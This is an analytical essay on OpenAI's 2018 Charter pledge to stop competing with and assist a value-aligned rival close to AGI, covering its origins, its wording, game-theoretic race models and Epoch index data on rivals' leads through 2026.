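# OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival close to AGI, and how close rivals have come

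## The 2018 pledge and where it came from

In April 2018 OpenAI, the San Francisco AI developer that later released ChatGPT, published a one-page statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter. Most of it sets out general aims, but under the heading "Long-term safety" OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

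The promise has no official name. Some people call it "stop and assist" and others "merge and assist". "Assist clause" is a neutral label, and "trigger" is a convenient word for the example condition. OpenAI still had the clause on its website in August 2026, but index.vn reported that the newer principles OpenAI published that April omit the offer to step aside.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has many definitions. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would have to do most paid work better than people do, without someone directing each step. A program that beats every human at Go falls far short of this, as does a chatbot that drafts good letters under supervision.

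The worry behind the clause is a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The runners would be what people now call frontier developers, the few organisations that train the most capable AI systems of their day. Suppose one of them needs six months to test a powerful new system properly, and its nearest competitor is three months behind. Testing in full then means coming second, so the developer is tempted to test less, and the competitor can do the same sum. OpenAI's remedy was to take itself out of the field. A leader who knows that the runner-up has stopped chasing and is lending a hand can afford the six months. (This only works if OpenAI is the runner-up that matters. A third developer close behind would keep the pressure on.)

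The two years in the trigger refer to how far the rival is from AGI, not how far it is ahead of OpenAI. The trigger would apply in the same way to a rival eighteen months from AGI whether it was three weeks or a year ahead of OpenAI.

This was an odd promise for a company to make. Competitors do merge and license technology to one another, but for a price, and when it suits both sides. OpenAI offered in advance to stop competing when winning would be worth most, and it named no price. It could make this offer because it was a nonprofit in April 2018, with no shareholders to object, and because it had defined its mission so that somebody else could complete it. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to build safe and beneficial AGI.

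### The founders and DeepMind

OpenAI's founders initially wanted to beat Google to AGI, rather than help whoever got there first. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought it almost definitely could not. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles this email and others released through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's own posts about it.

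OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory with the declared aim of building general intelligence, the year before. According to Fortune (2023), the new lab "aimed to be everything DeepMind and Google were not". In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) said the world would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". The assist clause applies that principle under a specific condition. The wording of the announcement has changed slightly since 2015. The copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* has the phrase "as is possible safely" about how broadly AI should be spread, but the word "safely" is missing from OpenAI's page today.

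The announcement also mentioned $1 billion in commitments, but much less arrived. OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, said the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk had suggested the $1 billion figure, telling the others that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

The best evidence of how close they thought DeepMind had come to AGI is an email Musk sent to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, on 19 February 2016, copying Altman and the chief technology officer, Greg Brockman. OpenAI (2024) published it in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk wrote that DeepMind's probability of creating "a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might not get past 50% "in 2 to 3 years", but would likely move past 10%.

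This is close in form to the trigger that OpenAI wrote down two years later, which was an even chance within about two years. No published document connects the two, so the likeness may be a coincidence, since an even chance is the obvious round number. Musk didn't define "a deep mind" either, and nothing in the email suggests that he calculated the odds. Still, it shows that at least one founder was already thinking about a rival in these terms, and by his own guess DeepMind had not yet reached that threshold. Sutskever was more skeptical in his reply the same morning, writing that the field lacked key ideas and had to solve several problems before it could reach human-level AI.

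By the middle of 2017 Sutskever had become more optimistic. In an email of 12 July he suggested that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", provided someone had the right algorithm. He expected the algorithm to take another two to four years, which points to having both between 2023 and 2025. In January 2018 Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might really happen within ten years. So they thought the two-year trigger could be met fairly soon.

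They also had far less computing power than Google. In the same July email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips on which researchers train neural networks. OpenAI had 600, and a staff of 55. Fortune (2019) noted that many corporate labs had another advantage, because they belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for server time.

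The founders split over money. In the autumn of 2017 they negotiated over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and by OpenAI's account Musk asked for majority equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman resisted. On 20 September they wrote to him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, and that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

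The founders who wrote the email thought DeepMind was the rival most likely to reach AGI first, and they trusted it least with AGI. Seven months later, OpenAI promised to help a project that was both close to AGI and value-aligned. It is hard to believe that these founders would have considered DeepMind such a project.

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that everyone else would end up irrelevant without immediate and dramatic action. He saw two ways out, a major expansion of either OpenAI or the AI work at Tesla, his car company. Brockman replied that evening that he wanted to expand OpenAI, and he listed what it had to do to keep the moral high ground, which he considered its best asset. One item was to put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wrote that OpenAI was trying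 to build safe AGI and was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" to do it.

Among the emails OpenAI has released, this is the nearest thing to a forerunner of the assist clause. It contains the fear of a race at the very end and the idea that losing can be better than winning badly, but no offer to help the winner.

Musk held a goodbye meeting with the staff on 20 February 2018. The public explanation for his departure was a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI development. OpenAI later said that he had put its chances at zero and meant to build a competitor inside Tesla. In an email that December, he did put OpenAI's probability of staying relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI chose and published many of these emails while fighting Musk in court, and parts of them are blacked out, so its narrative deserves some caution, though the dates and quoted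 words are more reliable.

### The draft and the heading below it

Altman sent Musk the text of the Charter on 2 April 2018, six weeks after the farewell, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. The assist clause in the draft, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, is almost identical to the one OpenAI published. The only substantive change was to the definition of AGI. The draft required AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work, and the published version dropped "creative", which widened the test to economically valuable work of all kinds.

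The section after "Long-term safety", titled "Technical leadership", is in tension with OpenAI's pledge to drop out of the race if the right rival is winning. OpenAI wrote there that to deal with AGI's effects on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and that advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough by itself.

The pledge doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's aim to lead. It covers only the last stretch before AGI, and until then OpenAI can compete as hard as it likes. The pledge arguably even depends on that lead, because a laboratory without talent or computing power of its own has little assistance to give, and its promise to stop competing would make no difference if it weren't competitive. Judging by the GPU counts of 2017, OpenAI had little to give up when it made the promise.

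Staying at the cutting edge adds to the race that the clause warns about. Sutskever's plan of July 2017 called for the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which he expected to require large amounts of capital. Each step of such a plan makes OpenAI a stronger competitor and brings in people who have paid for it to win. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, saw a different danger. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that a lab which could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing openly might be making things worse, since Google could copy any advance and run it at scale. On that view, OpenAI was already assisting a rival without having judged whether that rival deserved help.

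### Why they wrote it, and how people read it

OpenAI gave its reason for the clause in the clause itself, and said little more at the time. Sutskever told The Next Web (*The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real*, 2018) that there were well-established norms for building a strong technical lab, but hardly any precedent for an organisation trying to make the long-term impact of such technologies go well. He said OpenAI had worked with other institutions so that the principles would also feel right to people outside OpenAI. His remarks explain why OpenAI has a Charter, but not why it would include a promise to assist a competitor.

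A more specific account points to someone else, Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's safety lead. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on more than 200 pages of his notes. According to Tech Brew's summary, Amodei had pushed for the clause to go into the Charter and made it his top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated an investment from Microsoft in 2019. He isn't a neutral witness, because he now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals and a company that might one day claim to be the project the clause describes. But the notes date from his time at OpenAI. Tech Brew described the clause as an obligation to donate OpenAI's resources to the rival, which goes further than the published word "assisting".

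Readers in 2018 mostly noticed OpenAI's aim of building AGI rather than the pledge. The Next Web's article of 10 April focused on that aim, which the writer noted many people regarded as far-fetched science fiction. The article gave the pledge one sentence, saying that OpenAI would give up its own research once some other company looked close to AGI. That sentence has two errors. It omits the condition that the other project be value-aligned and safety-conscious, without which OpenAI would have promised to yield to anybody. It also says OpenAI would stop its research, when OpenAI had said only that it would stop competing with the other project and start assisting it.

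On 18 April Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, supplied the Charter with his statement and described it as a document that "governs how we as an organization approach our mission". He did not discuss the assist clause in his policy recommendations, which dealt with ethical norms, the workforce and the measurement of AI progress. The Charter also seems to have carried real weight inside the company. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for MIT Technology Review, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) then reported that by February 2020 the Charter had taken on "a quasi-religious quality". The article also relayed her finding that what OpenAI said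 in public did not match how it worked behind closed doors.

### From assisting to merging

On 11 March 2019, eleven months after the Charter, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that took on investors but stayed under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A few days earlier, Altman had written to Musk that he was already discussing a further investment of several billion dollars.

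OpenAI restated the pledge in new words in the announcement. It wrote that, as described in its Charter, it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization" to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritise safety, even if this meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors" (OpenAI, 2019).

In 2018 OpenAI *committed* to assist a rival in ways to be agreed, whereas in 2019 it was *willing* to merge with one, which is a specific and drastic form of assistance. The 2019 sentence also did not say that the partner had to be safety-conscious or close to AGI, and it omitted the two-year trigger. But it refers back to the Charter, so OpenAI was most likely abbreviating, and the 2018 conditions probably still applied.

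The new version added a financial risk for investors. Shareholders could lose their whole investment if the company merged on these terms, whereas a nonprofit that stopped competing would disappoint its staff and donors. OpenAI warned investors of this before they put money in, and all of them signed an agreement that OpenAI LP's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

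## What the wording requires and how long a lead it presumes

The investors who signed that agreement accepted a risk that OpenAI had described in two sentences of its Charter. Together they contain four conditions, and a rival has to meet all of them:

1. It is value-aligned.
2. It is safety-conscious.
3. It is close to building AGI.
4. It is ahead of OpenAI.

It makes sense to check whether a rival is value-aligned before working out how close it is to AGI, because the pledge doesn't require OpenAI to assist a rival that isn't value-aligned.

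### Reading the conditions

AI researchers usually call a system value-aligned when it pursues what people want it to pursue. OpenAI applied the term to a project, so it presumably meant the people in charge and what they want AGI for. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to use any influence it has over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", which gives some idea of the values it had in mind. A developer that planned to hand AGI to a single government would probably not count as value-aligned by that standard. But OpenAI never defined the term, and it matters a lot whether a rival can qualify by publishing a good mission statement or has to qualify by its behaviour.

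"Safety-conscious" is a weaker word than "safe", because a developer can worry about safety, employ people to work on it, and still release something dangerous. Given the clause's purpose, a more useful test seems to be whether the leader would spend extra time on precautions. If it would use the time to pull further ahead, OpenAI gains nothing by stepping aside.

Closeness to AGI is the only condition for which OpenAI gave a number, but the number is ambiguous because "success" could mean building AGI or building safe AGI. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and a 70% chance that the result is safe if it does. The rival meets the condition if success means building AGI, but not if it means building safe AGI, which has only a 42% chance.

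OpenAI didn't say who would judge the rival's chances. The rival's researchers might put them at 70% while OpenAI put them at 30%. It also didn't say what evidence would count, whether test scores, a look at the rival's unreleased models or a survey of experts. In the Charter, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing over time. If its rivals did the same, there would be less evidence just as the clause began to matter.

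OpenAI called the trigger "typical" and said only that it "might be" the condition, so OpenAI could decide that a rival with a 40% chance was close enough, or that a rival with a 55% chance wasn't because the case was unusual. OpenAI stated the commitment itself firmly, writing "we commit", and left only the timing and the details flexible.

The last condition depends on what "before we do" means in OpenAI's phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do". Suppose that in March OpenAI reaches even odds of building AGI within two years, in June a rival reaches the same odds, and by September the rival is ahead. If "before we do" means before OpenAI comes close, the rival doesn't qualify, because OpenAI came close first. If it means before OpenAI builds AGI, the rival qualifies, because it is now likely to finish first. The second reading is more sensible, because OpenAI's lead in March doesn't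 make the race in September any safer.

If a rival meets all four conditions, OpenAI has to stop competing with that project and start assisting it, though it can go on competing with everyone else. OpenAI can stop competing without the rival's consent, but the "case-by-case agreements" require it, and the rival might not want a competitor's engineers working on its project. If the rival refused, OpenAI could keep its promise to stop competing but not its promise to assist.

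OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft also had a clause that depended on AGI. Willison (2026) recounts that it would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, and that it appeared to end in April 2026. People could have argued for years over whether the clause had taken effect, but they would have been judging a system that already existed. The assist clause applies before anyone has built AGI, so OpenAI would have to act on a forecast of a rival's work.

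### Two years to AGI and no stated lead

OpenAI never said how far ahead the rival must be, and a long lead doesn't mean AGI is close. One developer could be three years ahead of another while both were about twenty years from AGI.

A rival's lead over OpenAI is easy to confuse with its closeness to AGI. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises a blog post which notes that Altman's predictions now put AGI roughly two years away and that OpenAI's flagship models trail Anthropic's and Google's on leaderboards. From this, the post concludes that OpenAI technically meets its own triggering condition.

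This argument has some merit. If OpenAI is two years from AGI and a rival is ahead of it, the rival must be less than two years away. But a leaderboard ranks models on what they can do today, and the gap between first place and third may be a few weeks of work. It doesn't measure how far anyone is from AGI, so the claim about timing rests entirely on Altman's prediction. Neither the ranking nor the prediction shows whether Anthropic or Google is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

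### How long the lead has to be

Although OpenAI named no lead, the clause can only do its job within a certain range. This is easier to see with some numbers.

Start with what OpenAI would give up. Suppose the rival's time to AGI follows an exponential distribution with a median of two years. This is the distribution for something that is equally likely to happen in any month so long as it hasn't happened yet. The rival's chance of building AGI within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/2), which comes to exactly 50% at two years, the edge of the trigger. Suppose also that OpenAI always gets there g years after the rival. OpenAI can only succeed within two years if the rival succeeds within 2 − g years, so for any lead of up to two years OpenAI's own chance is:

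1 − 2^(−(2 − g)/2)

OpenAI's chance is about 45% with a three-month lead (g = 0.25), 29% with a one-year lead, and zero with a two-year lead.

When a rival with a three-month lead is at the pledge's threshold, an even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI is nearly there too. If the rival's median time to AGI were eighteen months instead of two years, OpenAI would have a 55% chance of building AGI within two years, and would have to give that up because the rival was three months ahead. If the rival led by two years, OpenAI would give up much less, but the benefit would also be much smaller, because the rival would already have two years for safety work whatever OpenAI did.

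Under this distribution, a rival that hasn't built AGI after two years still has a 50% chance of building it in the next two, so there is a one in four chance that OpenAI would still be waiting after four years. OpenAI didn't say whether it could start competing again if the leader stalled.

The calculation so far assumes that the rival always wins, but OpenAI would also have to worry about helping a developer that would not have finished first. Suppose each developer's arrival date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the two dates are independent, and the rival's average date is earlier by the length of its lead. The gap between the dates then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 years. The rival's chance of finishing first is the cumulative standard normal probability at its lead in years divided by 2.1. A three-month lead gives about 55%,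 and a two-year lead gives about 83%.

The assumption that arrival dates are independent is weak, because developers read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire one another's staff. If AGI turns out to need an idea that nobody has had, all of them will be late. Correlation makes the order of finishing easier to predict, even though each developer's own finishing date is as uncertain as before. With a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the gap falls to 1.5 × √(2(1 − ρ)) years. At a correlation of 0.9 that is about eight months, and a rival with a three-month lead then finishes first 65% of the time. With perfect correlation the leader always finishes first, as in the exponential example.

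| Lead | OpenAI's own chance of AGI within two years (exponential example) | Chance the rival finishes first, independent dates | Chance the rival finishes first, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| 6 months | 41% | 59% | 77% |
| 1 year | 29% | 68% | 93% |
| 2 years | 0% | 83% | over 99% |

Suppose OpenAI would give up its own attempt only if the odds were at least two to one that the rival would finish first. If their finishing dates are independent, the rival needs a lead of about eleven months. If the dates have a correlation of 0.9, three and a half months is enough. For four-to-one odds, the required leads are about twenty-one months and seven months, respectively.

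The lead also has an upper limit. If proper precautions take a year, a rival more than a year ahead doesn't need OpenAI to stop. So the clause presumes a lead long enough to recognise but shorter than the time safety work takes. With highly correlated dates and a year of safety work, that is between about four months and a year. With independent dates, there is hardly any range left. These figures aren't estimates, because the standard deviation and the year of safety work are invented, but the lead would still be limited at both ends with other numbers.

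The lead could also change before anyone reaches AGI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that gaps between companies would likely grow if progress became extremely rapid. A lead of a few months today might then decide who reaches AGI first, making the leader easier to identify and less in need of help.

### A model of the race

These examples treat safety work as taking a fixed amount of time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead modelled how many precautions the leader would choose to take. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the technical report five years before the Charter.

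In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

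Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. The leader sets s at that level, or takes full precautions if Δ is larger than e.

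With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes a tenth of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At 0.1 or below, the leader can afford full precautions. (A lead of 0.1 here is one that a competitor could cancel by dropping a tenth of full precautions. It doesn't correspond to any number of months.)

This is the best theoretical argument for the assist clause. In the model, OpenAI's willingness to let another project complete its mission amounts to zero enmity towards a qualifying project. A runner-up with no enmity never gains by cutting corners, so the leader can take full precautions however small its lead is. Short leads made it hard for OpenAI to know whom to help, but they do no harm here as long as the leader believes OpenAI's pledge.

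Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over all the leads that chance might produce. With μ and enmity both set to 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 42% for two teams and 53% for three. They recommended encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims.

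Their most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams and μ and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% in that case, against 67% when every team knows all capabilities. This is a problem for the assist clause, because OpenAI has to know how far along a rival is before it can decide whether to help. If OpenAI has no enmity, its knowing this does no harm, but the information could still do harm if it reached a less friendly third developer.

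In the model, every team feels the same enmity toward its rivals, the race happens once, and a team can always trade safety for speed at the same rate. Because of these simplifications, the percentages are useful only for comparing one case with another.

### The third developer

If OpenAI drops out, the extra time this gives the leader depends on how far behind the next developer is. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of OpenAI and four months ahead of a third developer. If OpenAI gives up its own attempt at AGI, the leader can spend four months on safety instead of three. If the third developer is eighteen months behind the leader, OpenAI's withdrawal gives the leader fifteen extra months instead of one. OpenAI's help might extend the lead further by speeding the leader up, although the third developer could speed up in response.

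The race model gives a similar result. If the leader is 0.05 ahead of OpenAI and 0.1 ahead of the third developer, with an enmity of 0.5, OpenAI's withdrawal raises the leader's safety level from 0.1 to 0.2, which still leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the third developer is instead 0.45 behind the leader, the chance of disaster falls to 10%. So assisting the leader makes the outcome much safer only when the leader and OpenAI are both well ahead of everyone else.

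Stepping aside could make things worse. It moves the third developer up to second place, so if the leader runs into trouble, the winner may be a developer OpenAI trusts less than it trusts itself. If the third developer is also value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to AGI, OpenAI has two projects to assist. The promise refers to "this project", in the singular, and helping both could speed up the race between them.

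Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, found the same difficulty when they examined the clause under the European Union's rules against agreements that restrict competition. A deal between the leader and a competitor is more likely to be lawful if many other developers remain in the race, but the more that remain, the less the deal slows it. They call this a "catch-22" and suggest cooperating widely enough to dampen the race significantly while leaving some viable competitors, and starting as early as possible. An early start is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's pledge, under which it waits until the rival is probably within two years of AGI.

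### Cooperating while still competing

Askell and colleagues, all three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked what would make companies willing to develop AI responsibly when responsible development is slower. They argued that companies might all prefer a careful industry and still end up careless, because each fears that the others will cut corners. A company should be careful if the following holds, where p is its estimate of the chance that its competitor will be careful too:

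p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is the value to the company if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless.

Suppose a company's payoff is 4 if both it and its competitor are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 3 if only it cuts corners, and 1 if both cut corners. Being careful is then worthwhile if the company thinks there is a better-than-even chance that its competitor will be careful. If the two are close enough that the payoff for cutting corners alone rises to 3.5, the company needs to be more than two-thirds confident. These payoffs are invented, but Askell and colleagues make the same general point, that cooperation is harder when the frontrunners are close. They quote the assist clause as an example of how a company might respond to this problem. By promising to help a careful leader, OpenAI would reduce the disadvantage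 of being careful.

But by cooperation they meant keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and they wrote that companies could do this while still competing on research and development. If every developer kept up that investment, OpenAI would not need to step aside for anyone. The assist clause is a more drastic remedy, and the case for it is strongest when companies can't trust one another to keep to a common standard.

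They also raised the possibility that the race has no endpoint and companies will compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Developers would still have a reason to cut corners, but the clause would never take effect because there would be no endpoint for a rival to come close to.

### When two developers make the same promise

One possible remedy is for other developers to adopt their own assist clauses. If OpenAI and a rival both had one and agreed on who was ahead, the follower would help the leader, as intended. In the race model, neither would have any enmity or cut corners.

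The two companies might disagree about which is ahead. If each thought the other was, both would stop and offer to help, and they could easily sort that out by talking. More likely, each would think itself ahead, because a company knows about its own unreleased models but mostly sees only its competitor's released ones. If the two are level and each has an unreleased model three months better than anything it has released, each will see itself as three months ahead and neither will stop. Each may also doubt that the other is value-aligned.

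The obvious solution is for the two companies to exchange information, but that carries legal risk. Hua and Belfield consider OpenAI's clause a unilateral public statement, and EU law on anticompetitive agreements doesn't cover statements that are truly unilateral. If competitors responded with clauses of their own, regulators could treat the exchange of announcements as an agreement. Hua and Belfield advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt such a clause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the labs also fear that working with competitors may bring antitrust scrutiny.

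### A signal of intent

A defender of the clause could reply that this analysis reads too much into two sentences. On this view, OpenAI wanted to show what kind of organisation it was, not to set a rule that someone could apply to numerical probabilities. That would explain why it didn't specify who would judge, what evidence would count or how long a lead it assumed. A statement of intent can omit these details, though a contract would need them.

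Askell and colleagues provide some support for this, arguing that a company can earn trust by giving others information about its intentions, and that one company's trust can encourage another's. A rival that believed OpenAI would help might take more care years before anyone had to estimate the odds of AGI, so the clause could do some good even if OpenAI never had to act on it.

The pledge only works as a signal if people believe it. A competitor deciding whether to slow down for safety wants to know whether OpenAI would stop competing, but the wording always lets OpenAI answer that the rival isn't close enough to AGI or isn't value-aligned enough. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no clear line between keeping a vague agreement and breaking it. They also warn that trust can unravel in the same way it builds up.

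The clause was never precise enough to work as an automatic rule. That is a less convincing reason to ignore it, because OpenAI chose the word "commit" when it could easily have written that it hoped or intended to help. The fairest reading is probably that OpenAI promised to seriously consider helping once a suitable rival was close to AGI and ahead of it, and to stop competing if it decided to help. OpenAI would still have had to decide for itself what counted as close.

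## How far apart the leading developers have been

OpenAI can only forecast how close a rival is to AGI, but it can partly check whether the rival is ahead, because outsiders can test released models. A lead here means the time the trailing developer would need to match what the leading developer can do now. Nobody can observe this directly, so people estimate it by counting the days until a competitor matches a model's score, dividing a gap in scores by the yearly rate of progress, timing how long a model stays in first place, or comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Estimates from these methods can differ by months for the same two companies, and none of them covers models that a company has built but not released.

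### GPT-2, GPT-3 and DeepMind

In 2018 OpenAI and DeepMind were hard to rank because they were good at different things. DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself Go, chess and shogi by the end of 2017, and its AlphaFold programs won the main international contest for predicting protein shapes in 2018 and again in 2020. OpenAI had nothing comparable in either field, and its strength turned out to be language. No test covers both a Go program and a text generator, so DeepMind's lead in games can't be converted into months of progress toward AGI.

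In language the lags are easier to date. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and by August the chipmaker Nvidia had a model more than five times as large that predicted text better on a standard test. GPT-3 stayed in front for longer. OpenAI published it in May 2020, and DeepMind's Gopher, which beat it on most of the tests they had in common, appeared in December 2021. That looks like a lag of eighteen months, but DeepMind had trained Gopher by about the end of 2020 and took a year to publish it. The real lag was probably closer to seven months. (OpenAI must also have had GPT-3 for a while before publishing, which would add something back.)

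These comparisons are rough, and later tests don't help much. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of today's benchmarks would reveal little about models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The research organisation Epoch AI has extended its index of model capability back to December 2021, but it advises caution about its estimates from before 2023.

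### Epoch's index and the year of GPT-4

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, is the best public record of who has been ahead since 2023. A single benchmark is a poor guide over several years. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and once the best models all score close to the maximum, a benchmark can't separate them. Epoch gets round this by combining many benchmarks with a statistical model from exam scoring. Roughly, it assumes that

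expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the capability of the AI model, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch estimates all of these together. It can then compare two AI models that nobody has run on the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

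GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and no rival passed it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, which was 352 days later. Epoch AI found that no model since has led for as long, and that the runner-up, OpenAI's o1, managed a little over three months. Google needed fourteen months to pass GPT-4 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Meta needed sixteen with Llama 3.1. (Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, so Gemini is DeepMind's work too.)

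OpenAI therefore held the longest lead on this record. It had no reason to consider the assist clause during that year, because it was ahead.

In the early September 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI scores Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 and GPT-4 at 126.2, with 90% intervals that extend several points either side. That gap is too small to show that Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, so it is fairer to say that Anthropic drew level after a year.

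### Five spells with a rival in front

After that the top model changed often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The September edition gives the same numbers if you count Claude 3 Opus overtaking GPT-4 as one of the changes.

But this is a count of models, and OpenAI often replaced its own. For instance, GPT-5 took over from o3-pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro from GPT-5.3 Codex. Only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. OpenAI held first place for 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025, with short interruptions between these periods. The assist clause depends on which company leads, so "seven weeks at the top" overstates how often companies overtook each other.

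Rivals moved ahead of OpenAI five times before it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The table below shows each rival's margin over OpenAI's best model on the day the rival took the lead. It converts these margins to days at 14 points of progress a year, Epoch's estimate for the period since September 2024. For Claude 3 Opus, it uses Epoch's slower rate of about 8 points a year for the period before April 2024.

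| Rival model | In front | Days in front | Margin in points | Margin as time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 29 Feb to 9 Apr 2024 | 40 | 0.3 | 15 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 Jun to 12 Sep 2024 | 84 | 1.2 | 31 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 Mar to 16 Apr 2025 | 16 | 2.0 | 51 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov to 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | 2.8 | 72 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 Jun to 3 Sep 2026 | 86 | 0.8 | 20 days |

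The five spells total 249 of 917 days, or 27%. Google accounts for 39 of those days, or 45 if the Gemini 2.5 Pro spell starts on 25 March 2025, when Google announced the model, instead of on the date in Epoch's table.

The time a model spent in first place did not track the size of its margin. Gemini 3 Pro had the widest margin, worth about ten weeks of progress, but lost first place after 23 days. Claude Fable 5 had less than a third of that margin and kept the lead nearly four times as long. A model's time in first place depends heavily on when the next company is ready to release something, so it is a poor measure of how long that company would need to catch up.

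The last row is also the least certain. Epoch added benchmarks and revised its estimates over the summer of 2026, and the top few models were close enough that their order changed. ProPakistani reported in June that Epoch had Fable 5 first at 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro second at 160. By 11 July, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), the new GPT-5.6 Sol had replaced GPT-5.5 Pro in first place, with a score of 161.6. Later that month, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* still listed GPT-5.6 Sol first. In the September edition, Fable 5 is again above both OpenAI models, at 162.5. Depending on the edition, Anthropic led for 86 days, for the 30 days until GPT-5.6 Sol came out, or not at all.

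Counting the days until a rival matches a score has the same weakness. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July. In one edition of Epoch's table both models score 147.10, so a rival took 84 days to match o3. In the September edition, Grok 4 scores 0.15 points below o3, and the first rival to reach o3's score is Gemini 3 Pro, released in November. The lag becomes 216 days, although the models themselves had not changed.

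### Converting points into weeks

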